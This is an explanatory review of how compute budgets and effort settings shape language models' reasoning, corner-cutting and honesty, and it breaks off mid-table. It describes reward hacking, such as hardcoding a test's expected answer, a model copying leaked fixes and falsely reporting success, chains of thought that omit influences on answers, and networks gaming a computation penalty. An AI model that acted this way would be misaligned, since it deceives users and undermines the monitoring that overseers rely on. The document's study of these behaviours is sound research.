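# How compute budgets change reasoning effort, corner-cutting and honesty in language models

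## What a compute budget is and what it might change

A large language model is a program that continues text. These programs power chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude, and coding assistants that read files, run commands and edit software. A compute budget is any limit or price on the computation that a model spends on a task. The same model can spend very different amounts of computation on the same task. In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on mathematics, science and programming problems at different effort settings. On problems that a model solved at every setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

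People set budgets to save money and waiting time, but a budget may also change what a model does. A model with a small budget might skip a check or present a guess as a fact. If the budget is large, it might check more, or it might find cleverer ways to avoid doing the task as intended.

### Tokens and written reasoning

Language models read and write text in tokens, units that are often a word or part of a word. Almost all of these models are transformers, neural networks that pass their input through a fixed stack of layers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the basic loop, in which the network reads the text so far, computes one new token, appends it and starts again with the longer text. One run through the layers is called a forward pass. Providers charge by the token, so people usually count a compute budget in tokens.

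A chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes out before or between its answers and actions. A reasoning model routinely writes one because its developers trained it to with reinforcement learning. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) explains the method using DeepSeek-R1, an early Chinese reasoning model. The model attempted mathematics and programming problems, and an automatic checker scored each final answer 1 if correct and 0 if not. Training then made the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The developers rewarded only the answer and its format, not the reasoning in between, yet the model learned to work step by step, notice mistakes and go back. The written reasoning grew because it helped the model reach correct answers. The training did not require the reasoning to describe accurately how the model reached them.

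Writing helps because a forward pass has limited depth. When people trace a program by hand, the variables after the tenth step depend on their values after the ninth, so a thousand helpers working in parallel save little time. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates an upper bound on the length of a chain of dependent operations between one written token and the next. For Google's open Gemma 3 models, the bound ranges from 4,490 elementary operations for the 1-billion-parameter version to 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. To do a longer serial computation, the model has to write down intermediate results and continue from them in later passes.

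Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much computational power a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens. Let *t*(*n*) be the number of intermediate tokens it may write for an input of *n* tokens.

- If *t*(*n*) grows only with the logarithm of *n*, the transformer gains little.
- If it grows in proportion to *n*, the transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, a simple device that reads symbols in order and updates a state. Under standard conjectures, a transformer that answers at once cannot do this.
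- If it can grow as any polynomial in *n*, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) similarly shows that *T* written steps are enough to solve any problem that a Boolean circuit of size *T* can solve.

These theorems describe what an idealised transformer could compute with the right weights, but a particular trained model may use its tokens badly. Still, there was evidence by 2021 that intermediate steps help in practice. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes an experiment from that year in which a model with 6 billion parameters was trained to answer school mathematics problems without intermediate steps, and its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. The content of the tokens matters as well as their number. Meaningless filler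 tokens let a transformer do more work in parallel, but according to *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (2025) they add less computational power than a chain of thought, where each token can carry a result forward.

Visible tokens track computation less closely in the newest models. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites OpenAI's disclosure that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, can complete many more tasks without a chain of thought than earlier models could. Press reports attribute this to a "looped" design that lets the model do more reasoning internally, but OpenAI has not clearly confirmed that explanation. A token count may understate how much such a model reasoned.

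### Four kinds of budget

The simplest budget is a hard cap, which cuts the model off at a set limit. A developer who uses Claude through Anthropic's programming interface sets a maximum number of output tokens, and generation stops when the output reaches it, even if the response is unfinished. GPT-6 Astra can write at most 128,000 tokens in one response, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. A cap works even if the model has no information about it.

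Other budgets give the model an amount to aim for. This can be a number in the prompt, such as an instruction to think for 512 tokens, or a named effort setting. Anthropic's current models, Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, offer the usual range of low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Fable 5.2 defaults to high and the other two to medium. Anthropic's *Effort* calls the setting "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". At low effort a model can skip thinking on simple problems but still thinks on hard ones, while at max it works without regard to how many tokens it uses. The setting also affects tool calls, which coding assistants use to read files and run tests. At lower effort, a model makes fewer and terser calls.

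OpenAI uses the same five names for GPT-6 Astra and adds a "none" setting on its faster GPT-6.1 Terra. The names do not stand for fixed amounts of thinking. Anthropic warns that a given level on Claude Sonnet 5.5 does not produce the same amount of thinking as on Claude Sonnet 5, so "low" in one experiment may allow much more thinking than "low" in another.

Training can also make a model reason more briefly, even when the prompt doesn't mention length. In *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with a reward that included a length penalty to favour shorter reasoning. Its chains of thought shrank by 65%. People who use a model like this see no budget setting and may not know that there is a budget.

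Lastly, an agent (a model that acts through tools over many steps) can have an allowance that it watches run down. Anthropic's *Task budgets* works through a case in which Claude has 100,000 tokens to check a body of code for security problems:

| Step | New tokens counted | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| Claude thinks and calls a tool | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| Claude reads the result, thinks and calls another tool | 6,800 | 88,200 |
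| Claude reads the second result and writes its findings | 7,200 | 81,000 |

As Claude works, a marker in the conversation shows it how many tokens are left. The budget is advisory, and Claude may overrun it when stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing. Some earlier models get a coarser count. Anthropic's *Context windows* says that Claude Sonnet 4.6 gets a message after each tool call showing the tokens used and left, for example 35,000 used out of 1,000,000. That total is the most text the model can take into account at once, not a budget a user set for the task.

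A single request can combine several kinds of budget. One of Anthropic's examples sets high effort, an allowance of 64,000 tokens for the whole job and a cap of 128,000 on each response. Which kind an experiment varies matters, because a model can ration its tokens only if it has information about the limit. An agent that hits a cap it wasn't told about leaves its work unfinished, while one told it has 5,000 tokens left can skip the tests and write its report early.

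### One bug, several ways to fail

Suppose a user's program has a function that counts the days between two dates. One automated test fails because the function counts 28 days from 1 February to 1 March 2024, a leap year, instead of 29. The user asks a coding assistant to find the cause, fix it, run all the project's tests and report what it did.

The assistant might simply get the fix wrong. It reads the function, sees no rule for leap years and adds one that makes every fourth year a leap year. It runs all the tests, they pass, and it reports this truthfully. But 2100 will not be a leap year, so the function still fails for some dates. Further tests with known answers would expose the mistake, and an accuracy score measures only mistakes of this kind.

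Or the assistant might add a line that returns 29 whenever the two dates are the ones in the failing test. This is a shortcut, which means a way of producing an acceptable-looking result while skipping work the task called for. It is also specification gaming, or reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task's stated test through an action its designers or users did not intend. Some shortcuts don't game a test, such as repairing the function properly but never running the other tests, which was also part of the job.

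Accuracy scores don't always reveal shortcuts. If the project's history already contains someone else's fix, the assistant can copy it, and the code will be correct. To detect this, a researcher has to read the log of the assistant's actions, or remove the history and see whether its success rate drops. Whether copying counts as a shortcut depends on the task. It is often the right choice in ordinary programming, but it defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to measure problem-solving ability. Copying may take more tokens than solving the problem directly and still be a shortcut, because the definition is based on skipped work rather than saved computation.

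Honesty is a separate matter. The assistant could repair the function correctly, run one test and write that all the tests pass. That statement would be dishonest even if they would all have passed, because honesty here means that what a model tells its user matches what it has grounds to believe. Researchers can measure honesty by comparing the report with the log. In one task, Sun and colleagues saw GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort report that its output met a numerical requirement, but the benchmark's checker rejected the output. The report was false, but whether it was dishonest also depends on what the model's own checks had shown.

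The assistant can also express doubt. Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If the assistant claims 90% confidence in each of a hundred repairs, about ninety should work. Measuring this takes many reports, since one failed repair is compatible with 90% confidence. Abstention means declining to answer or saying it doesn't know, as when the assistant reports that it could not find the cause. An assistant that always abstained would never make a false claim about a repair, but it would be useless, so measuring abstention also requires measuring how often the model could have succeeded.

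A chain of thought can leave out something that influenced the answer, even when the code is right and the report is true. Suppose the user had added, "I suspect it's the leap years." The assistant goes straight to the leap-year rule and repairs it correctly, but its chain of thought derives the diagnosis from the code alone and omits the remark that led it there. The chain of thought lacks faithfulness, which is how well it reflects what actually determined the answer. A researcher can test for this by running the request many times with and without the remark. If the remark changes the diagnosis but the reasoning never mentions it, the chain of thought is incomplete.

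In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) ran tests of this sort on open models with a difficult medical diagnosis task. They looked at correct answers that the models could not have given without a chain of thought. The patient's sex influenced at least 19% of those answers, but the models almost never mentioned this in their reasoning. A model can therefore need its written reasoning to reach an answer and still omit something that influenced that answer.

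Monitorability is how well a monitor, often another language model, can detect a given property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes. Bürger and colleagues sort these properties into why a model gave an answer, what steps it took and what it produced. A chain of thought can reveal one of these without revealing another. If the assistant writes in its reasoning that the test covers only one pair of dates, so returning 29 will do, a monitor can catch the gaming even when the final report leaves it out. The same reasoning may omit the user's remark. Measured faithfulness and monitorability can also diverge. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that training for brevity lowered faithfulness in most of their settings but left monitorability mostly intact.

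### Two opposed expectations

Now give the assistant the same request at low effort and again at max. There are reasons to expect more corner-cutting at either end.

Token scarcity is the more familiar reason for taking shortcuts. Running all the tests uses tokens and doesn't change the code if the repair is already correct. An agent that weighs the likely benefit of another step against the tokens it would use (the value of computation) will drop such steps first when tokens are scarce. Anthropic similarly warns developers that Haiku 5.5 is more likely to skip a search or a check, or to stop early, in long agent prompts at low effort. If scarcity is the main cause, shortcuts, unsupported claims and confident guesses should all become rarer as the budget grows.

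But extra reasoning may also help a model cut corners. A model needs some reasoning to notice that a test covers only one pair of dates, or that the project's history contains the answer, and more to write a report that conceals the shortcut. Sun and colleagues observed the first step on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks whose original files could expose the correct fix in the project history. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. This is one behaviour of one model on a leaky benchmark, and reading a fix is very different from lying about it. Still, it is direct evidence against the idea that a large budget keeps a model solving tasks as intended.

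Both expectations could be right, but about different acts. A larger budget removes the reason to omit a step such as running the tests, but it also gives the model room to search the history for a fix. An experiment that allows only one of these shortcuts could make effort look purely protective or purely harmful, depending on which one it allows.

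## How a rational agent spends costly computation

An agent that skips the tests when tokens are scarce may be careless, or it may be using its tokens well. To tell which, we need a standard for how much thinking to put into a task. Economists, computer scientists and psychologists have worked on one since the 1950s, mostly with people in mind. Its current form is resource rationality, the view that we should judge a mind by how well it uses limited computation, taking into account the time and effort that thinking takes.

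### From "good enough" to "worth the cost"

Classical economic theory described a person who knows the options, can rank every outcome and picks the best. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected that there was no evidence that people do such calculations in choices of any complexity. He proposed a simpler procedure, now known as satisficing, in which a person sets a level that counts as satisfactory and takes the first option that reaches it. In one of his examples, a homeowner who is selling a house settles on $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers arrive one at a time, and the owner has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next, which takes almost no thought because the owner only has to compare the offer with $15,000.

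Simon also tried a version of this on two chess positions. Sixteen moves, eight by each player, allow about 10<sup>24</sup> legal variations. By exploring only moves that might lead to a clearly won position, he needed to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each position. He argued that limits on computing capacity belong among the fixed conditions of a problem, like the offers in the house sale. A procedure that is rational for one mind can therefore be wasteful or impossible for another.

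An agent that satisfices doesn't have to estimate how much time and computation further search would take. In the late 1980s, computer scientists began to include that estimate in the agent's calculations. They called this metareasoning, or reasoning about how to reason. *Reflection and Action Under Scarce Resources* (1989) describes a system that controls how much effort it puts into a problem before acting, and applies the method to high-stakes medical decisions.

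Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, worked out when such a system should stop. In one of their models, a program improves its answer steadily as it runs. After *t* seconds the answer is worth 1 − e<sup>−*kt*</sup>, where *k* sets the speed of improvement, and each second of delay costs *c*. The net value peaks at the moment when a little more computing adds exactly as much as it costs:

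*k*e<sup>−*kt*</sup> = *c*, which gives *t* = ln(*k*/*c*)/*k*

With *k* = 0.1 and *c* = 0.04, the program should run for 9.16 seconds. Doubling the penalty for delay, *c*, to 0.08 cuts this by about three quarters, to 2.23 seconds. Once *c* is as large as *k*, the program should act immediately.

### The value of one more step

Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the idea a general form in 1991. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, restate it with tokens as the computations. Let *b* be what the agent believes now, *a* an action it could take and *U*(*a*) the value of that action. A computation *c* changes the agent's beliefs to *b*′, but the agent can't know in advance what *b*′ will be. The value of the computation is

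VOC(*c*, *b*) = E[max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*U*(*a*) | *b*′)] − max<sub>*a*</sub> E(*U*(*a*) | *b*) − cost(*c*)

The value of a computation depends on how much better the agent expects to do by thinking and then taking the action that looks best than by acting now. A rational agent carries out the computation with the highest value, then recalculates the values from its new beliefs. When no computation has a positive value, it stops thinking and acts.

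*Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of Russell and Wefald's work, gives two reasons a computation may not be worth running. Its benefit may be too small to justify the resources it uses, or it may be unable to change the agent's choice. Suppose the coding assistant is 60% sure that the leap-year rule causes the bug and 40% sure that a time-zone setting does. Acting on the right diagnosis is worth 1, so acting now is worth 0.60. A check that settled the question would raise this to 1, a gain of 0.40 before accounting for the tokens used. A weaker check might move the 60% to either 55% or 65%, with equal probability. The assistant would pick the leap-year rule in both cases, so its expected value would still be 0.60, and the check would not be worth any tokens even though it would make the assistant's beliefs better informed.

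Suppose a model's immediate guess on a question is right 60% of the time, and successive blocks of 1,000 tokens raise its accuracy by 15, 8, 4 and 2 percentage points. A right answer is worth 1.

| Blocks used | Chance of being right | Gain from last block | Net value at 0.05 per block | Net value at 0.10 per block |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | – | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 75% | 0.15 | 0.70 | **0.65** |
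| 2 | 83% | 0.08 | **0.73** | 0.63 |
| 3 | 87% | 0.04 | 0.72 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 89% | 0.02 | 0.69 | 0.49 |

At 0.05 per block, the agent stops after two blocks because the third would add only 0.04. At 0.10, it stops after one. The agent is eight points more accurate at 0.05, but it stops at the right point in both cases. If a right answer were worth 2 instead of 1, every gain would double, and the agent would run three blocks at 0.05 and two at 0.10.

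Looking one block ahead works here because each block adds less than the one before. Horvitz and Breese show more generally that there is a single best stopping point if returns diminish throughout and the cost of each further moment never falls. This condition fails if, for example, the first block only sets up an equation and adds 2 points, while the next solves it and adds 20. If each block costs 0.05, an agent that looks one block ahead will answer immediately and get 0.60, although using both blocks would have given it 0.72. So an agent that stops early may be weighing costs correctly but not looking far enough ahead.

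### Choosing a cheaper way to think

An agent can also change how it thinks. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) uses the Rubik's cube to show how limited computation shapes human solutions. Any scrambled cube can be solved in at most 20 moves, but finding those moves takes an enormous lookup table. The fastest human solvers accept around 50 moves in return for much less computation, using a method that fits in a short booklet.

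Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, make the choice of method the centre of their theory. Out of all the strategies *h* that a mind is able to carry out, the resource-rational one is

*h*\* = argmax<sub>*h*</sub> { E[*u*(result)] − E[cost] }

Here *u*(result) is the value of the resulting decision or belief. The cost covers the time and mental resources that the strategy uses, because they are then unavailable for anything else. Lieder and Griffiths suppose that evolution and learning have already found good strategies for common situations, and that people mostly apply these instead of solving the equation for each choice. Training could likewise give a language model good strategies, so that it uses tokens sensibly without ever calculating the value of a computation.

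*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) provides the classic evidence that people change strategies. It breaks each strategy into elementary steps, such as reading a number or comparing two numbers, and measures effort by counting them. Suppose someone is choosing between four flats that differ in rent, size, location and noise. The full method multiplies each flat's score on each feature by that feature's importance, adds up the results for each flat, and picks the flat with the highest total. This takes 16 multiplications, 12 additions and 3 comparisons. Comparing the flats only on the most important feature and picking the best one takes much less effort.

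Payne and colleagues simulated ten strategies on many choices of this general kind. Some simple strategies came close to the accuracy of the full method with far less effort, but none did well in every situation. When time was short, several of them were clearly more accurate than the full method. This is probably because someone using the full method may run out of time after scoring only two of the four flats, while someone using a simple strategy has already finished.

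Two experiments then tracked which information people looked at before choosing. People adapted strongly to time pressure and to the kind of options on offer, and their behaviour matched, to a significant degree, the strategies the simulation had found efficient.

Switching to a simpler method under a time limit is weak evidence that people weigh costs, because they may not have time to finish the full one. A better test is to let people think for as long as they like and charge them for the time. *When time is money* reports two experiments in which delay reduced what participants could earn. Participants generally adapted to this pressure, but not always. Those told to emphasise accuracy had lower expected payoffs than those told to save effort, presumably because their extra care cost more than it earned.

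Researchers can also charge for each piece of information. In the experiments behind *Discovering Rational Heuristics for Risky Choice*, participants chose between gambles with hidden payoffs and paid a fixed fee for each payoff they clicked to reveal. Their clicks showed researchers which strategy they used. Lieder and Griffiths describe how a computer program derived the best strategy for low-stakes choices in which one outcome was much likelier than the rest. The strategy is to check only the payoffs for that outcome and take the first gamble that pays enough. Researchers hadn't known of this strategy before, and a follow-up experiment found people using it on the kind of problem it suits. This is among the better evidence for the theory because the program derived the strategy before researchers observed people using it.

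People fall short of the ideal. In studies of planning that Lieder and Griffiths review, participants achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between decision quality and time, and their choices of what to think about matched the optimal strategy about 55% of the time.

### Three predictions for language models

**Effort should be greatest on problems of middling difficulty, where thinking helps most.** Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and each block of computation subtracts 0.05. If a model's immediate guess is right 97% of the time, further thinking can add at most 0.03, so the model should answer straight away. On the question in the table, it should use two blocks. If a problem is so hard that each block raises the chance of a correct answer by only one percentage point, the model should give up straight away.

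Human memory seems to work similarly. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model of recall in which people use a feeling of knowing to continue a search while success is likely and end it early when it isn't. A language model that uses the most tokens on problems it can't solve is not behaving like a rational agent, unless it can't recognise those problems in advance.

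**When computation carries a larger penalty, a rational agent should favour strategies that use less of it.** The assistant might patch the date function quickly, which takes one block and works 70% of the time, or first read all the code that uses the function, which takes four blocks and works 90% of the time. With a penalty of *p* per block, the quick patch is worth 0.70 − *p* and the careful repair 0.90 − 4*p*, so the careful repair is better whenever *p* is below about 0.067. If the penalty rises from 0.05 to 0.10, a rational assistant switches from the careful repair to the quick patch.

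The theory takes the reward as given. If the reward depends only on passing the failing test, returning 29 for the tested dates is another strategy, and it should become more common as tokens become more expensive because it uses few of them. Searching the project's history for someone else's fix should become less common if it uses many tokens compared with the alternatives. The theory can therefore produce both of the opposed expectations about budgets and corner-cutting. The rise in copied fixes that Sun and colleagues saw at higher effort fits this pattern, but it would count as support only if a separate measurement showed that copying used more tokens than the alternatives.

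**A rational agent should drop checks and admissions of doubt first when nothing rewards them.** Suppose 5% of the assistant's repairs are faulty. Running all the tests uses compute worth 0.05 and would let it find and fix half of those faults. If a working repair is worth 1 and a faulty one 0, the tests gain only 0.025 on average and aren't worth running. If a faulty repair is instead worth −3, fixing one gains 4. The tests then gain 0.10 on average, and the assistant should run them.

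The same logic applies to admitting doubt. If a right answer scores 1, and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, then any guess with some chance of being right beats abstaining. The agent would waste tokens by estimating its confidence, because the estimate can't change what it does. If a wrong answer scores −*w* instead, the estimate becomes useful, because answering beats abstaining only when the chance of being right is above *w*/(1 + *w*). With *w* = 3 that threshold is 75%, so an immediate guess that is right 60% of the time is worse than abstaining.

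Lieder and Griffiths point out that someone's beliefs about astronomy may have almost no effect on the decisions that matter in their life. In that case, the theory favours forming those beliefs with little mental effort, even if this makes them less accurate.

A perfectly adapted agent would skip an act that brings no reward, whatever its token budget. It would do an act that brings a small reward when tokens are plentiful and drop it as they become scarcer. If training gave a model no reason to admit doubt, a larger budget should not make it more candid. Budget size should matter most for checks and admissions that training rewarded weakly.

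### The cost of deciding what to compute

Working out the value of a computation itself takes computation. Deciding whether that calculation is worth doing takes more, and so on without end. The computer scientist Ernest Davis and the psychologist Gary Marcus raised a version of this objection in a commentary published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They argued that a serious theory of this kind has to assume that people trade effort against decision quality optimally, and that this assumption contradicts common sense.

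Lieder and Griffiths reply that perfect decisions about how to think would be even harder to compute than perfect decisions about how to act, so a resource-rational mind instead uses a rule that takes little computation and works well on average over the situations to which it has adapted. It will sometimes act too hastily and sometimes overthink, which means an isolated mistake doesn't refute the theory.

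Choosing what to compute can also take little time. Horvitz and Breese include this time in their equations, and in the example above, finding the best stopping time takes 0.01 seconds, compared with 9.16 seconds of useful computing. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2018) had a program learn how to choose its computations on three kinds of problem: when to stop, how to divide computation between options, and how to plan. It came close to the best possible performance on all three, and it was also useful in a simulated emergency, even after they counted the time spent choosing.

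An agent can avoid an endless regress of deciding how long to deliberate by using a learned rule that takes little computation. But the rule works less well the more a situation differs from those in which the agent learned it. If a language model learned to ration tokens on school mathematics, the theory gives little reason to expect it to ration them well when repairing software.

### Can any behaviour be called optimal?

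The more serious objection is that the theory may explain too much. In the worked example, stopping after one block is optimal if a block costs between 0.08 and 0.15, stopping after two is optimal if it costs between 0.04 and 0.08, and stopping after three is optimal if it costs between 0.02 and 0.04. An observer who can choose the cost can therefore make an agent that stops at any of these points look rational. An observer who can choose the reward has the same freedom, since an agent that skips its checks may place no value on what they protect.

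Christopher Bates, Chris Sims and Robert Jacobs raised this worry in another commentary on the article. Researchers had explained decisions by limited time, memory by limited storage and language by the effort of speaking. Bates and his colleagues warned that using a different limit for every case could turn the theory into a collection of "just-so" stories. They proposed using a single limit on how much information a system can carry for all cases.

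Lieder and Griffiths answer that the limits are real properties of the brain, so researchers can measure them separately. When no measurement exists, a model should have to predict behaviour that wasn't used to build it. They concede that the limits are hard to measure, which can make their models hard to refute in practice. They also describe resource rationality as a method for finding good explanations, not a claim that people are rational. That defence is fair, but it means that a well-fitting model doesn't show that the mind it describes is rational.

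### What would make the theory testable on models

Language models remove part of this difficulty. A researcher can set a penalty for each token a model uses, which nobody can do for a human thought. The researcher can also count the tokens and run the same question hundreds of times. De Sabbata and colleagues included a per-token penalty in a training reward.

A test could start by measuring how accuracy changes with more thinking. Researchers would stop a model at different points on many similar questions, ask for its answer each time and plot the accuracy, which gives the first two columns of the table above. They would then let the model decide when to stop. If it stops after two blocks, its behaviour fits a price between 0.04 and 0.08 per block. Next they would double the value of a right answer. The gains become 0.30, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.04, so for any price in that range the model should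 now stop after three blocks. If it still stops after two, the theory has failed on that question, because no price in the range fits both results.

Researchers could study honesty the same way, by keeping the price of tokens fixed and changing only the penalty for a wrong answer. A resource-rational model would check its answers more and abstain more often as the penalty rose. A model that abstained equally often under every penalty would be following a habit or a fixed rule.

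Several problems could still spoil such a test. A token penalty stated in the prompt may have little influence on a model trained under a different one, so the model may not make the trade-off the researchers described. A model that weighs the penalty correctly may also stop at the wrong point because it misjudges how much further thinking would help. To tell this error from a failure to weigh the penalty correctly, researchers would need to ask the model how confident it was at each stage. Finally, the token count has to reflect the computation being penalized, which is less certain for models that can do more of their reasoning without writing it down.

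## How budgets are built into language models

A rational agent stops thinking when the expected benefit of another step no longer justifies the computation. A language model's design doesn't guarantee that it will do the same, so developers have to either interrupt the model while it reasons or train it with a reward that falls as it uses more tokens. The idea of penalizing a neural network for its computation is older than today's chatbots, and so is the problem that a network can learn to avoid the penalty without computing less.

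### Networks that learn when to stop

In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) let recurrent networks determine how much to compute on each input. A recurrent network reads a sequence one item at a time and carries a state forward from each item to the next. It ordinarily updates this state once per item, but Graves's networks could update it many times before moving on. After each update, an extra component called a halting unit produced a number between 0 and 1. The network added up these numbers and stopped updating the state for that item once their sum reached 0.99.

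Suppose the halting unit gives 0.3, 0.5 and 0.4. The running totals are 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2, so the network stops after three updates. Its output is a weighted average of the three intermediate outputs. The first two have weights of 0.3 and 0.5, and the last gets the remaining 0.2. The network pays a "ponder cost" equal to the number of updates plus that remainder, which is 3.2 here. Training then minimises

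error + τ × ponder cost

where τ is the price of pondering. Without a price, a network would tend to ponder for as long as possible to avoid errors.

In one test, networks received 64 numbers at once and had to report whether an odd number of them were ones. Guessing would be wrong 50% of the time. Networks that couldn't ponder were wrong almost 40% of the time, while those that could, with τ at 0.03 or below, had a mean error under 5%. But the results depended heavily on τ, and Graves could choose it only by trying many values. He noted that a more principled choice would be possible if errors and computation could be measured in a common unit, such as money.

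Graves also described a version that penalized the *expected* number of updates, treating each halting number as the probability of stopping at that point. Networks trained this way learned to "cheat", as he put it, a form of specification gaming aimed at the compute budget itself. Suppose the halting unit gives 0.98, just under the threshold, then eight zeros and then a 1. The formula gives a 98% chance of stopping after one update, so the expected number is only 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × 10 = 1.18, although the network performs all ten. The tenth output has a weight of only 0.02, but the networks compensated by making their last outputs much larger than their first.

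*PonderNet* (Banino, Balaguer and Blundell, 2021) replaced the penalty on steps with a gentler pressure. At each step, a halting unit gives the probability of stopping there if the network hasn't already stopped, and training pulls the stopping times towards a distribution with a chosen average. On the same odd-or-even task, a network with a chosen average of 10 steps settled at about 3. On problems larger than any in training, it used about 5 steps and was still almost perfectly accurate, while Graves's method did no better than chance.

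### Cutting reasoning short or dragging it out

A reasoning model ends its chain of thought by writing a marker, then gives its answer. Whoever runs the model can control when this happens. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) did so with an open model of 32 billion parameters, which they first trained for 26 minutes on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning from a Google model. They call their technique budget forcing. To shorten the reasoning, they insert the end marker once the model reaches a set limit, so it has to answer with whatever it has worked out so far. To lengthen the reasoning, they replace the marker with the word "Wait".

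In one example, the model counted two *r*'s in "raspberry" and tried to stop. After the inserted "Wait", it reread the question, counted again and found three.

On the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, this raised accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%. The test has only 30 problems, so the gain is two more correct answers. Accuracy levelled off by the sixth "Wait", and blocking the marker too often could send the model into repetitive loops.

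*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that most of the apparent benefit of longer reasoning came from the forced cut-offs. Models do badly when they have to answer halfway through their reasoning, so accuracy rises as the token limit does. Adding "Wait" had inconsistent effects, with accuracy rising after the fourth "Wait" and falling after the fifth. A graph in which accuracy climbs with the token limit may therefore mainly reflect the harm done by cutting reasoning short.

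Interrupted models also waste tokens. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model with a limit of 2,000 thinking tokens used 453 of them on understanding the problem. It reached the limit before finding its mistake and gave a wrong answer. After being trained to work within a limit, the model used 166 tokens on that stage and solved the problem.

### How a model learns an effort setting

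An effort setting is a word or number that has no reliable effect until training connects it to behaviour. The Chinese company DeepSeek explains how it made this connection in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). The instructions placed before the user's message include an effort number from 1 to 100. During training, the model answers each question several times at each of several effort levels. Each response earns a reward for its result, minus a charge for its reasoning tokens:

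charge = *k*(*b*) × reasoning tokens / reference length

*k*(*b*) = *k*<sub>0</sub> e<sup>−(*b* − *b*<sub>min</sub>)/*d*</sup>

Here *b* is the effort number, *k*<sub>0</sub> is the penalty per token at the lowest effort level used in training, and *d* sets how quickly the penalty falls as effort rises. If *d* were 25, the penalty per token would be about 7.4 times as large at effort 50 as at effort 100.

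Training compares each response only with other responses to the same question at the same effort, and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. To make up for its length penalty, a long response has to be much more successful than a short one at low effort, but only slightly more successful at high effort. DeepSeek's customers choose between "low", "high" and "max", which stand for effort numbers of 50, 75 and 100.

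DeepSeek motivates the exponential token penalty with Horvitz and Breese's stopping rule, applied to tokens instead of seconds. If each further token adds exponentially less to the chance of success, a per-token penalty that falls exponentially as the effort number rises makes the best length increase linearly with that number. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation because the effort number can also change how the model reasons.

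In tests on eight reasoning benchmarks, raising effort from 25 to 100 made responses 2.0 to 3.1 times as long. On MathArena Apex 2025, a set of very hard competition problems, the average response grew from 29,100 to 86,100 tokens and accuracy rose from 25.3% to 65.6%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of advanced science questions, accuracy rose by only 1.3 percentage points. When the model worked as a coding agent, higher effort always used more tokens, but accuracy rose unevenly and sometimes fell.

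The penalty is also capped. Once a response reaches the cap, additional tokens don't increase the penalty, so it no longer discourages longer responses.

The weight of a length penalty is hard to choose, as it was for Graves. *e1* (2025) describes training a model of 1.5 billion parameters with a fixed length penalty and an effort number in the prompt. With a penalty weight of 0.0001, changing the effort number affected neither length nor accuracy. The number had an effect only when the weight was ten times larger. *e1* proposes defining effort relative to the model's own responses during training, which avoids the need to choose a weight.

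### The same answers under different rewards

Much research on shorter reasoning uses one of three simpler rewards. Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained models with all three and found that the rewards affected faithfulness differently.

**ThinkPrune** sets a hard cap. Hou and colleagues tell the model that its output should stay within *L* tokens, and discard everything after that point before scoring:

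reward = 1 if a correct answer appears within the first *L* tokens, otherwise 0

**L1** sets a target. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, add "Think for *n* tokens" to each question, with *n* drawn at random between 100 and 4,000. Let *C* be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The reward is

*C* − α × |*n* − length|

With the paper's α of 0.0003, missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction lowers the reward by 0.3. A second version, L1-Max, treats *n* as a maximum. Its reward is *C* × [α(*n* − length) + 0.5], with the part in brackets kept between 0 and 1.

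**The group-relative reward** comes from the developers of Kimi, a Chinese model. It compares each response with the shortest and longest that the model wrote for the same question:

λ = 0.5 − (length − shortest) / (longest − shortest)

A correct response earns 1 + βλ, where β sets the weight on length. A wrong one earns β × min(0, λ), so it can lose reward for being long but never gain any for being short.

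Suppose a model answers one question four times. The cap and the target are both 2,000 tokens, and β is 1.

| Response | ThinkPrune | L1 | L1-Max | Group-relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, 1,000 tokens | 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| Correct, 2,000 tokens | 1 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
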